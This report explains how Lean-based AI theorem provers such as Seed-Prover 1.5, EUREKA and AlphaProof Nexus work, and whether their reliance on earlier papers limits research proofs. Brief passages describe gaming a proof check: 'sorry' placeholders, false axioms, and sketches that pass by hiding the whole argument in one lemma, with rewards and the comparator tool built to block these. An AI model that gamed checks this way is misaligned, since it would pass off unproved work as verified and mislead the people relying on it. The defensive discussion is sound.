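# Automated theorem provers and research mathematics: the problem of depending on earlier papers

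## Competition problems, research problems and machine-checked proof

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence. In 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Today's provers are large language models, or systems built around one. Many write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs in such a language are called formal proofs, to distinguish them from natural-language proofs, the mixture of prose and symbols that mathematicians publish.

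*Seed-Prover 1.5* (December 2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance on its prover of the same name, said that the prover was strong on competition problems but could not contribute to research, because research results depend on many earlier papers. A year later, AI systems prove open problems, so that explanation can be tested on real cases. Judging those cases requires knowing what a research proof needs that a competition proof does not, and what a computer's check of a proof covers.

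### A contest answer and a research theorem

The best-known competition is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Teams of six pre-university students work on six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. An invented example, much easier than a real IMO problem but of the same type, is to find every positive integer n for which n + 1 divides n² + 1. Since n² + 1 = (n + 1)(n − 1) + 2, the number n + 1 must divide 2, so n = 1. This solution uses only school algebra. A real problem may take a gifted student hours, but that time goes into finding an idea, and the student does not need to look up a paper.

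Now suppose a mathematician studies a family F of networks, meaning points with lines between some of them. She wants to prove that every network in F with n points contains at least n/3 points with no line between any two of them. Her proof is a few sentences long:

- One earlier paper proves that every network in F is planar: one can draw it on a flat sheet without crossing lines.
- Another proves that no network in F contains a triangle, that is, three points with a line between each pair.
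- Herbert Grötzsch proved in 1959 that three colours suffice for the points of any planar network without triangles, if no line may connect two points of the same colour.
- So colour the network. One of the three colours covers at least n/3 of the points, and no line connects any two of those.

The family and its two papers are fictions. Grötzsch's theorem is real, and its proof fills a paper of its own.

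A dependency graph shows the structure of such a proof, with a box for each definition and theorem and an arrow from each box to the results that use it. In this example, arrows run from the definition of F to the planarity theorem and the triangle theorem. Arrows run from both of these, and from Grötzsch's theorem, to the intermediate result that three colours suffice for every network in F. A last arrow leads from there to the new theorem. Anyone who wants to check everything must also follow the arrows that lead into Grötzsch's theorem from his own sources, and so on backwards, which hardly anyone does. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on people and journals they know.

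The graph is weakest at its arrows, where a proof can fail even though every cited paper is correct. Suppose the triangle paper uses "triangle-free" to mean only that no region of the drawing has a triangle as its boundary. Take four points with a line between every pair, drawn as a triangle with the fourth point in the middle. Put one extra point in each of the four regions, counting the outside, and connect it by a single line to one corner of that region. The extra lines mean that no region has a plain triangle as its boundary, so the network counts as "triangle-free". But the original four points still need four colours, so Grötzsch's theorem does not apply and the proof fails. The paper's conclusion still happens to hold for this network, since the four extra points have no lines among them and four is more than a third of eight.

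Something similar happened in a settled area of applied mathematics. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents translated textbook theory about recovering an unknown quantity from noisy measurements into Lean. One textbook theorem gives conditions under which a recovery method converges to the right answer as the noise shrinks. It assumes the error is at most c·δ^(ν/(ν+1))·ρ^(1/(ν+1)), where δ is the noise level, ν and ρ describe how smooth and how large the unknown may be, and the constant c must work for every ρ at once. Zero is an allowed unknown for every ρ, so letting ρ shrink to zero forces the method to return exactly 0 on all data no larger than the noise. The standard method, Tikhonov regularisation, does not do that, so the theorem does not apply to it. Clason's own lecture notes had cited the theorem to prove that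 Tikhonov regularisation converges, which is true but needs a different proof.

Nobody caught this by reading. The project required an example satisfying the hypotheses of every theorem, and the agents first gave a trivial one here, the operator that sends everything to zero. Only when the researchers insisted on non-trivial examples did they notice that this theorem was the one that had none.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

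Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013. The contest problem above looks like this in it:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem only_one (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) (h : n + 1 ∣ n ^ 2 + 1) : n = 1 := by
  have a : n + 1 ∣ (n ^ 2 + 1) + 2 * n := ⟨n + 1, by ring⟩
  have b : n + 1 ∣ 2 * n := (Nat.dvd_add_right h).mp a
  have c : n + 1 ∣ 2 * n + 2 := ⟨2, by ring⟩
  have d : n + 1 ∣ 2 := (Nat.dvd_add_right b).mp c
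  have e : n + 1 ≤ 2 := Nat.le_of_dvd (by norm_num) d
  omega
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The statement introduces a natural number `n`, a hypothesis `hn` that n is positive, and a hypothesis `h` that n + 1 divides n² + 1; its conclusion is `n = 1`. Words such as `ring` and `omega` are tactics, small programs that produce proof steps. A tactic turns the current goal into simpler goals, and the user (human or AI) continues until none remain (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, 2024).

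`Nat.dvd_add_right` is a dependency, a library theorem that the proof uses without proving it again. The theorem has its own hypothesis, and Lean rejects the line unless the proof supplies evidence for it, here `h` and later `b`. This makes formal proof directly relevant to the trouble with citations. In the network example, "triangle-free" would refer to one fixed definition, and Lean would reject any attempt to use a theorem about the other notion in its place.

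The first line of the file loads Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have formalised. Human reviewers check what goes in, and most work in Lean starts from this library.

A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. Tactics can be long and buggy, and an AI system can write its own, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. A reader therefore needs to trust only the kernel, which everybody uses, rather than each new proof.

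There are two ways around proving something. One is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof:

```lean
theorem cited_result (n : ℕ) : n < n := by
  sorry

theorem new_result : 1 < 1 := cited_result 1
```

Lean flags `cited_result` with a warning. But `new_result`, which is absurd, has a complete proof given the line above it, and the editor shows the usual marks of success beside it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that these marks appear even when a dependency contains `sorry`. The other way is to declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the axiom is false, no proof that depends on it can be trusted.

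The command `#print axioms new_result` lists every axiom that the theorem uses, directly or through its dependencies, and any `sorry` appears there as `sorryAx`. For a finished proof, the list should contain at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A formaliser can also add the cited theorem to the new theorem as an extra hypothesis. The command does not list hypotheses, so a reader has to spot it in the statement.

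### What the check leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof derives the formal statement from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Someone who can read both the formal and published statements has to judge whether the formal one is faithful, meaning that it says the same thing. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University quoted by the Simons Foundation, adds that the check does not show whether a result is interesting, since Lean will also certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

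Division by zero shows how a faithful-looking statement can go wrong. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's designers had to pick one for x/0, and they picked 0. The kernel therefore accepts this:

```lean
theorem strange : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The statement "there is a real number x with 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but true in Lean, where x = 0 satisfies it. The symbol `/` in Lean denotes a slightly different function from the one in a textbook, so there is no inconsistency.

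Lean's users call such stand-ins junk values and chose them for convenience. In a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, where Lean users discuss their work, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the standard example: (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, with no need to assume that c is nonzero. Junk values are also less dangerous than they look. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean (2025)* points out that only the definitions in a theorem's *statement* affect its meaning. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, involves only addition, powers and "not equal", so a proof can divide by zero without changing what the theorem means.

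Subtler cases do slip through. Clason and colleagues had a lemma that compares the dimensions of two spaces, the larger of which may be infinite-dimensional. The agents used a Mathlib function that returns 0 for the dimension of any infinite-dimensional space. The hypothesis that the first dimension is smaller than the second was therefore false whenever the second space was infinite-dimensional, so the formal lemma did not cover those cases. It was true, and the kernel accepted it, but it was weaker than the lemma on paper.

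*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of automatic checks on some 10,000 Lean statements in 13 versions of five widely used test sets. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These figures are not error rates, because many of the other warnings are probably harmless and the versions overlap. The paper also describes a case from the Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people now use to test AI systems. The prover Aristotle solved Problem 124 in a Lean version weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed the weakness until the trivial proof appeared.

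For proofs by AI systems, the Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter tool, comparator. A trusted person writes a file that contains only the statements to be proved. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves those statements and uses only permitted axioms, and it can run several independently written kernels. This prevents a prover from altering the statements unnoticed, but it does not catch mistakes in the trusted file.

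Someone therefore has to read the formal statements. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it. Their group practised with a game in which a language model translated a theorem into Lean twice, once with a subtle error, and players had to find the incorrect version.

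### How a prover works

Most current provers generate a proof, check it and repair it in a loop. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a public proving service of the same name, which is a good example because it uses an openly available language model with no special training in proof.

1. A user submits a Lean file with `sorry` where a proof should go.
2. The model works out a plan and sends candidate steps to Lean, up to 32 at a time.
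3. Lean returns error messages, or the goals that remain, and the model revises its attempt.
4. On a long search the main agent can start up to eight helpers, each with its own copy of the file, and merge parts of what they bring back.
5. Comparator checks the finished file. If a run ends without an accepted proof, a new run starts from the saved file and notes.

Across eight test sets with 2,012 entries, first attempts proved 83.4%, and restarts raised this to 94.2%. On 24 recent competition problems, restarts raised the number proved from 5 to 22.

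Provers also split a hard theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that they can prove separately and then combine. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists the sizes of the company's published formal proofs for the 2025 Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. The proof of problem A1 has 652 lines and 23 theorems, and the proof of A3 has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems. In effect, the prover builds a small dependency graph for each problem. Unlike in the network example, every result in this graph is either already in Mathlib or something the prover can prove itself.

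### Competition results in 2026

By these standards, competitions are now almost too easy to be a useful test. At the IMO in July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each entered a model that scored full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best AI results a year earlier, from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were 35 points out of 42. Ganguly and colleagues list three systems that produced formal proofs in Lean of all six 2026 problems, while EUREKA solved five. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's prover solved all twelve problems from the Putnam competition of 6 December 2025, eight of them within the exam time.

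PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, shows the same pattern. Seed-Prover 1.5 had proved 86.5% of them. On 13 November 2026, five entries on the public leaderboard stood at 100%, one of them after its makers corrected two faulty statements. EUREKA proved 670, at an average cost of 17 cents per problem. Old Putnam problems may well be in the models' training data, so these scores alone would not show much, but the 2025 and 2026 contests were new when the provers attempted them.

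StochBench, a less famous test in the same evaluation, is more informative about research. It has 450 targets from graduate-level probability. For 114 of them, the definitions are in Mathlib or in files that come with the test, and EUREKA proved 111 (97%). The other 336 concern objects that Mathlib does not define, so their statements include the needed properties as hypotheses. EUREKA, using the same model, proved 243 of these (72%). Ganguly and colleagues conclude that missing definitions account for most of the gap. That is plausible, though the targets without library support may also be harder mathematics, and at least two of them are false as stated.

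## Seed-Prover 1.5: the diagnosis of December 2025

ByteDance made its remark about earlier papers in the conclusion of a paper on building and training a prover, Seed-Prover 1.5. The prover's design matters for judging the remark because the system cannot cite results from outside Mathlib and must prove anything else it needs.

### From a prose proof to a Lean proof

The user supplies a theorem as a formal statement in Lean. Three language models then divide the work.

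1. A natural-language prover, which ByteDance developed from its general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, arranged as a series of lemmas.
2. A sketch model turns this into Lean. It states every lemma formally with `sorry` in place of a proof, and writes out in full how the theorem follows from the lemmas.
3. An agent connected to Lean tries to prove or refute each lemma.
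4. If the agent refutes a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch. If the agent can do neither, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem and goes back to step 1.
5. The search ends when every lemma has a proof, or when the splitting reaches a fixed depth.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* includes a sketch for a problem from the 1999 Putnam competition: if a polynomial p with real coefficients is never negative, show that it is a sum of squares of polynomials. The sketch has five lemmas, two of which are bookkeeping. The other three carry the argument:

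- If p is not zero, then p = h²q for some polynomials h and q, where q is strictly positive everywhere. (Each real root of p has even multiplicity, since otherwise p would change sign there, so h can take half of the factors.)
- Any strictly positive q is a sum of two squares, q = f₁² + f₂². (Its roots come in complex conjugate pairs, so q = |f₁ + i·f₂|² on the real line.)
- Therefore p = (h·f₁)² + (h·f₂)².

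The explanations in brackets describe what remains to be proved. The main proof compiles while the lemmas still contain `sorry`, so Lean can check that the five lemmas imply the final theorem before any of them is proved. In a dependency graph, Lean has checked the arrows into the final theorem but not the lemmas they start from.

The agent in step 3 sends Lean one lemma at a time and keeps those that compile. Older provers mostly sent either a single tactic at a time or a whole proof after long reasoning. The agent can also run numerical experiments in Python and search Mathlib for theorems close in meaning to a query. An attempt ends after 64K tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or 28 tool calls. After a failure, the agent can summarize what it tried and start a new attempt from the summary. The full system gives each lemma a "3×3" budget of three runs with up to three attempts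 each.

For the invented theorem about the network family F, a good sketch would list the planarity theorem, the triangle theorem and Grötzsch's theorem as lemmas, and the final colouring argument would compile immediately. Seed-Prover 1.5 would then have to prove each of the three lemmas that Mathlib didn't contain, whereas a mathematician would cite three papers.

### What the training rewarded

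ByteDance trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and rewards strengthen whatever worked. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted a complete proof and −1 otherwise. The practice problems came from public collections and from textbooks that the company had formalised, including some from the Graduate Texts in Mathematics series.

The team filtered these problems with an earlier version of the model. It dropped as too easy those the model proved more than three times in up to 32 attempts, and it also dropped those the model could not prove under any prompt. Over about a thousand training steps, the success rate on the remaining problems rose from roughly 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10. The filter was sensible for training, but it meant that the agent never worked on a theorem it could not prove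 because it lacked an earlier result, and so never practised noticing that a proof depends on an earlier paper.

The sketch model needed a different reward, because Lean will accept a worthless sketch. A sketch could state a single lemma identical to the theorem, leave it as `sorry`, and compile. Let N be the number of lemmas, F the score from Lean's check of the sketch, and Q a quality score from a language model acting as judge. The reward was

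R = 1 if N ≥ 3, F ≥ 0 and Q ≥ 0.7, and R = −1 otherwise.

The natural-language prover examined each lemma, and a sketch failed if any lemma was false. The judge compared the sketch with the prose proof and checked whether the lemmas were easier than the theorem. Its instructions also covered junk values, such as the 0 that Lean assigns to a divergent infinite sum, and required it to reject any sketch that hid the whole argument in a wrapper lemma. Such a judge can be wrong, but its errors only waste time, since the agent still has to prove every lemma in Lean.

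### The two main tests

Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) translated 640 Putnam problems by hand into formal languages to create *PutnamBench*. The provers they tried solved only a handful. The set had grown to 660 problems when ByteDance used it.

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to research. It collects problems in algebra, the study of structures such as groups and rings, whose elements one can add or multiply by fixed rules. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. The problems come from more than twenty textbooks, university exams, research papers and the Stacks Project, a large online reference work.

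One FATE-H problem is to prove that the group Z₃ × Z₉ has exactly 108 automorphisms. Its elements are the 27 pairs (a, b), with a counted modulo 3 and b modulo 9, and an automorphism is a rearrangement of these pairs that respects addition. It is determined by where it sends (0, 1) and (1, 0). The pair (0, 1) can go to any of the 18 elements of order 9. The pair (1, 0) must go to one of the nine elements that give zero when tripled, but not to the three that are multiples of the element chosen for (0, 1). That leaves six choices, so there are 18 × 6 = 108 automorphisms.

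One FATE-X problem is to find two different commutative rings R and S that become the same ring once a variable x is added to each. Melvin Hochster published such a pair in 1972. A solver could in principle invent one, but someone who knows Hochster's paper already has much of the work done. So knowing the literature can help on FATE-X, even though the test does not require searching it.

Jiang and colleagues chose algebra because its problems need little input from other fields and Mathlib covers it well. These are good reasons for a test of reasoning in Lean, but they make FATE a weak test of dependence on papers. FATE-X is a partial exception, because 38 of its 100 problems use definitions that Mathlib lacked, 2.4 new ones on average. The test file supplies the definitions but none of the usual theorems about them, so a prover has to develop that small piece of theory itself.

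PhD students and postdocs in algebra each had two and a half hours for five problems. They solved 73% of those from FATE-H and 21% of those from FATE-X. The best language models that Jiang and colleagues tested solved 3% of FATE-H and 0% of FATE-X in Lean, with 64 attempts at each problem.

### Results and budgets

ByteDance measured computation in H20-days. One H20-day is a day's work by one H20, an Nvidia chip. Of the three settings compared here, "Seed-Prover 1.0" is the July 2025 predecessor, and "agent alone" is the new agent without prose proofs or sketches.

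| Setting | Budget per problem | PutnamBench (660) | FATE-H (100) | FATE-X (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.0, medium setting | 18 H20-days | 331 | 35 | 9 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, agent alone | 8×8 attempts | 359 | 57 | 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 580 | 80 | 33 |

The 580 solved problems were 88% of the test at the time; the public leaderboard's 86.5% is based on today's larger set. Most took no more than a few hours, but some took more than two days. The number solved grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each doubling added about the same number of problems.

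*Seed-Prover 1.5* does not pursue the comparison between the last two rows. The agent alone and the full system used the same version of Mathlib and the same search tool, and neither had access to any papers. The full system added prose proofs, repeated splitting and more computation, which raised the number of FATE-X problems solved from 10 to 33. At least 23 of the problems the agent failed to solve could therefore be solved without additions to Mathlib or access to papers.

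The system proved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, using up to 40 H20-days per problem. It failed on A5, which other systems soon proved; *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports a proof in 235 minutes. Nobody needed a research paper to prove A5, so the system failed because of its reasoning or search time.

The Erdős problems were the only test that involved questions from research. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists 15 that the system proved, from number 124 to number 958. The team played this down. It judged the solved problems to be relatively simple, and said that in further cases, which it left off the list, the prover had only proved a trivial version because the Lean statement was wrong. Problem 124 is on the list, although it is the one that Aristotle solved in a version weaker than Erdős intended. The list gives only numbers, so it does not settle which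 version Seed-Prover 1.5 proved. (Later provers have done better on the Erdős problems.)

The agent's searches of Mathlib are more direct evidence of dependence. It searched once or twice on average during an attempt at a Putnam problem, but about ten times on FATE-H, more than a third of its 28 permitted tool calls. So FATE-H proofs rest on earlier results, and the agent found and used them well enough to prove 80% of the problems with the rest of the system's help.

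This narrows the diagnosis. Relying on earlier results does not by itself stop a prover, at least when those results are in Mathlib, where they are easy to search and Lean checks every hypothesis each time a proof uses one. A published paper is harder to search, and a theorem on page 30 may use notation defined on page 4. If the prover misreads the theorem, no automatic check catches the mistake.

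The ByteDance team also saw later versions of the agent search less while proving more, and concluded that the model had learned library results during training. A model might learn the contents of papers in the same way, which makes it harder to test whether it needs to find them.

### The "dependency issue"

In the conclusion, the team concedes that its system cannot make mathematical contributions comparable to those of human experts. It puts this down to a "dependency issue" inherent to frontier research. People who set IMO and Putnam problems deliberately choose ones that require no knowledge of particular research papers. Significant progress in mathematics, by contrast, typically depends on combining insights from many related papers. The team names three connected tasks:

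1. identifying the most influential and relevant papers;
2. carrying out natural-language proofs that build on those papers;
3. developing scalable ways to formalise both the papers and the results derived from them.

According to the conclusion, solving all three would make it possible to generate formal mathematical research on a large scale, which could eventually help resolve some open conjectures.

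The contrast between competitions and research is correct, but the evidence offered for the causal claim is weaker. Competition problems are also known to have fairly short solutions, while an open conjecture may be false or may need an idea that nobody has had. Any of these differences could make a prover fail at research. The experiments do not show which one is responsible, because none varied the prover's access to papers.

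A system that could do tasks 1 and 2 would already be contributing to research, since mathematicians contribute every day without formalising anything. Task 3 is necessary only if the contribution must be a formal proof whose dependencies are also formal. That is the natural goal for a Lean prover, but the team says that its systems also fell short of helping with frontier problems in natural language. Failure at task 3 would not explain that, and neither would Mathlib, since a prose proof does not use it.

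### Three explanations for the same scores

The team attributes the low score on FATE-X to greater complexity and the limits of Mathlib's coverage, which is not the reason it gives in its conclusion. Failure on hard problems therefore has at least three possible causes: the reasoning may be too difficult for the model, the library may lack definitions and theorems that the proof needs, or the proof may need a result from a paper that the model does not know. Each would make scores fall as problems get closer to research, as they do, so separating the causes takes experiments that change one factor at a time.

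#### Reasoning

One way is to keep the library fixed, give no access to papers, and use a stronger model. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its system runs a general-purpose language model in a repair loop much like EUREKA's, with a summary of what the model has learned after each rejected proof. The model can search Mathlib but not the web. On FATE-X, using the same library, the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 43 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 81 and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.

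Differences in budget do not explain the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $38 per problem and Gemini $113. DeepSeek's run was much cheaper, but a configuration error had switched off its summaries, so its score of 43 may understate what the model can do.

So within a year, better models overcame most of what had stopped Seed-Prover 1.5 on FATE-X. The comparison with its score of 33 is imperfect because Moalla and colleagues used a version of Mathlib several releases newer. Newer models may also have seen solutions in training, since FATE's problems come from books, exams and papers. Withholding web search does not rule this out, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure it for closed models.

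#### The library

Prose proofs can help test the library explanation, because a gap in Mathlib cannot spoil a proof written in English. Jiang and colleagues had experts mark prose proofs by DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. When they asked it for prose only, a single attempt at each FATE-X problem was correct 43% of the time, and gaps in Mathlib cannot explain the other 57%.

On FATE-H the same model showed a separate weakness, which should count as a fourth cause. It could often prove a problem in prose but could not write the proof in Lean. Of the 100 prose proofs it wrote on the way to a Lean proof, 71 were correct, but none of its Lean proofs were, even with 64 attempts per problem. When the experts examined the 71 failed translations, they found that 70 used invented Mathlib theorems or misused real ones, and that 70 had errors in the Lean language itself.

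Moalla and colleagues removed the library search tools and the tools for testing fragments of Lean, leaving Gemini 3.1 Pro only the file and Lean's error messages. Its FATE-X score dropped from 63 to 49 with the same cap of $50 per problem. On a set of 100 Putnam problems, a smaller Gemini model's score fell from 69 to 49.

Restoring any one search tool, or just the ability to test fragments, recovered most of the loss. This suggests the model mainly needed a way to check its guesses about what Mathlib contains. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, found a smaller benefit from search on Putnam problems, much less than the gains from repeated repair and from a memory of past attempts. This may be because their agent could consult its tools only once before each new proof.

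Two papers on Mathlib search, *LeanSearch v2* (2026) and *Lean Finder V2* (2026), isolate this factor more strictly. Each runs one fixed prover on FATE-H and changes only the search engine, and *Lean Finder V2* also tests the prover without semantic search (search by meaning). These experiments measure how well a prover finds what is in Mathlib, so they cannot measure how much it is hindered by what is missing.

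That requires the same model to attempt problems inside and outside the library's coverage, as in the StochBench comparison by Ganguly and colleagues. FATE-X would allow another such comparison, between the 38 problems that need new definitions and the other 62. But the ByteDance team reports only its total of 33 successes, which could all be among the 62. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 10 problems, so it must have proved at least 28 of the 38. Missing definitions evidently make a problem harder but not impossible to prove.

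A model can also fill large gaps itself. In one run of h1, a model proved the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which implies that at any moment some pair of opposite points on the Earth has the same temperature and air pressure. The accepted file had 7,124 lines. Using a theorem already in Mathlib takes one line, so the model must have built most of what it needed.

Another case shows how much the outcome depends on the model and the method. Using Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed eleven times to prove a classical theorem of Burnside's about permutation groups, at a total cost of $6,000. MerLean-Prover proved it with the same model by splitting it into 32 parts, and h1 proved it after switching to GPT-5.6 Sol.

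#### The literature

All these problems can be solved without finding a paper, so none of this evidence directly addresses the dependency problem. The best available hint comes from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research questions stated in Lean. Moalla and colleagues tried h1 on 236 targets that the collection marked as open. It settled eight, two of them after the researchers had corrected the statement. One of the eight concerns a sequence of whole numbers that starts 4, 16, with each later term given by a rule involving division and rounding. The conjecture was that the sequence also satisfies a much simpler rule, a(n) = 4a(n−1) − a(n−3) + a(n−4).

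A prover without access to papers can settle some open questions, so the strong form of the diagnosis, that provers cannot contribute until they handle the literature, is false. The weaker form may still be true, because nobody knows why the prover failed on the other 228 targets. Some may be false or extremely hard, and some may have a one-page proof from a paper that was unavailable to the model.

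The three causes also overlap. When a paper is missing, a strong enough prover can supply the proof itself, as h1 did with Borsuk–Ulam. But if the cited work fills forty pages, a prover that can't cite it has to rediscover all forty before making what would otherwise be a short argument. On this view, the dependency issue is a claim about how quickly that extra work grows as mathematics gets deeper, and better models push the limit back without removing it.

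A direct test would take recent theorems whose proofs depend on known papers, and give the same model each theorem under three conditions. For the network theorem they would be:

- the formal statement alone;
- the statement, with the text of the two papers about F and of Grötzsch's paper;
- the statement, with the three cited theorems already written in Lean as hypotheses.

If the model fails under the first condition but succeeds under the second, it lacked the literature. If it succeeds only under the third, it had the papers but could not turn them into Lean, which is the problem described in task 3. If it fails even under the third, the problem is reasoning, since only the colouring argument remains. Success under the first condition would mean that the model had rebuilt the cited results, and it would then be useful to measure how many more resources that took. The theorems and the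 papers they cite would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the first condition would not really withhold them.

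## AlphaProof Nexus and ArXivLean: formal provers on open problems and new theorems

Two evaluations from 2026 come close to the first of these conditions, in which a prover gets a formal statement and no papers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus proved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. ArXivLean, a benchmark from MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on theorems from new papers, and the best model proves 47% of the current theorems. Both numbers depend heavily on how people chose the problems.

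### The AlphaProof Nexus evaluation

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave their agents Lean files in which an open problem appears as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. An agent could add definitions and lemmas between marked lines but could not change the statement. If the problem was a yes-or-no question, the agent also had to fill in the answer.

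The basic agent generates, checks and repairs proofs in a loop like EUREKA's, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model. If `sorry` remains when a session ends, the model adds a comment to the file on what it has learned, and a new session starts from that file. Many copies of this loop run independently until one succeeds, and a tool similar to comparator checks the finished file.

The full agent has two additions. It can send an unfinished lemma to AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier prover for olympiad-level problems, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Its copies also share a database of partial proofs. Lean doesn't score partial proofs, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks them, seven at a time, by how promising they look. The system turns these rankings into chess-style ratings, and new sessions mostly start from highly rated proofs.

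Neither agent had a tool for finding papers. Unless a user put background reading into the prompt, earlier results had to come from Mathlib or from what Gemini had learned in training.

The team ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in the Formal Conjectures collection in early February 2026, with a limit of 3,000 sessions per problem. The agent proved nine (2.5%) at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. The success rate was similar to h1's on open targets from the same collection.

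The second test set came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which records conjectures along with its sequences. From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini picked 500 that looked interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous, and translated them into Lean. Eight dropped out because of a Lean upgrade. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. Of the remaining 492 conjectures, it proved 44 that a manual review then found to be correctly stated and previously unproved. The 9% success rate is more than three times that on the Erdős problems, which is unsurprising, since Gemini had picked these conjectures partly for their suitability.

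#### The basic agent against the full one

The team then ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved, and it solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. The choice of language model mattered much more. The basic agent solved none of the nine with either of two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

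This comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, and the basic agent might have solved some of the other 344. Still, the result fits the evidence from FATE-X that better general models overcame much of what had stopped Seed-Prover 1.5.

### What the nine proofs rest on

DeepMind released the Lean files, and team members wrote prose versions of the proofs. Most of these are between half a page and two pages long, and the shortest proves a variant of problem 138.

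Colour each of the numbers 1, 2, …, N red or blue. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every such colouring contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The question, from 1981, is whether the gap between W(k) and W(k+1) grows without limit. The agent proved that the gap is at least k:

1. Colour the numbers up to W(k) − 1 so that no k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. The definition of W(k) guarantees that this is possible.
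2. Add the next k numbers one at a time. Colour each one red, unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, in which case colour it blue.
3. The method gets stuck only at a number n that would complete both a red sequence with spacing r and a blue sequence with spacing b. Each sequence already has k numbers below n. These cannot all come from step 1, so the largest of them is one of the new numbers, which means that r and b are at most k − 1.
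4. Now take the number n − r·b. It is b steps back along the red sequence and r steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue.

The method therefore never gets stuck, and W(k+1) ≥ W(k) + k. The only earlier result this proof uses is van der Waerden's theorem, which guarantees that W(k) exists.

Problem 125, open since 1996, concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least a fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large enough N. The agent proved that they do not. By a theorem of Dirichlet's, there are powers 3^k and 4^m whose ratio is as close to 1 as one likes. The last k digits of a number of the first kind form a number less than half of 3^k, and the last m digits of a number of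 the second kind form a number less than a third of 4^m. The sums therefore miss about a sixth of each block of about 3^k numbers. Repeating the argument at larger and larger scales multiplies the share of numbers that are sums by at most 0.99 each time, so it shrinks to zero along those scales.

The other proofs use tools of similar age, such as the Chinese remainder theorem, Bertrand's postulate (there is always a prime between n and 2n), Behrend's construction of large sets without three equally spaced numbers, and the infinite Ramsey theorem, all of which date from before 1950. The agent's file could import only Mathlib and the definitions supplied with the problem, so if Mathlib lacked one of these results, the agent had to prove it or find a way around it.

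None of these proofs depends on a recent paper, but recent or specialised papers had come close to some of the answers. After DeepMind announced its proofs of two questions in problem 12, readers of the Erdős problems website noticed that a small change to the construction in the original paper would also have answered them. They also noted that the answer to problem 846 follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales, published in 2024. An internal OpenAI model had found a solution to 846 independently. In these cases a mathematician with the right paper might have had a shorter route, but the prover did not need the paper because the missing piece was small enough to reinvent.

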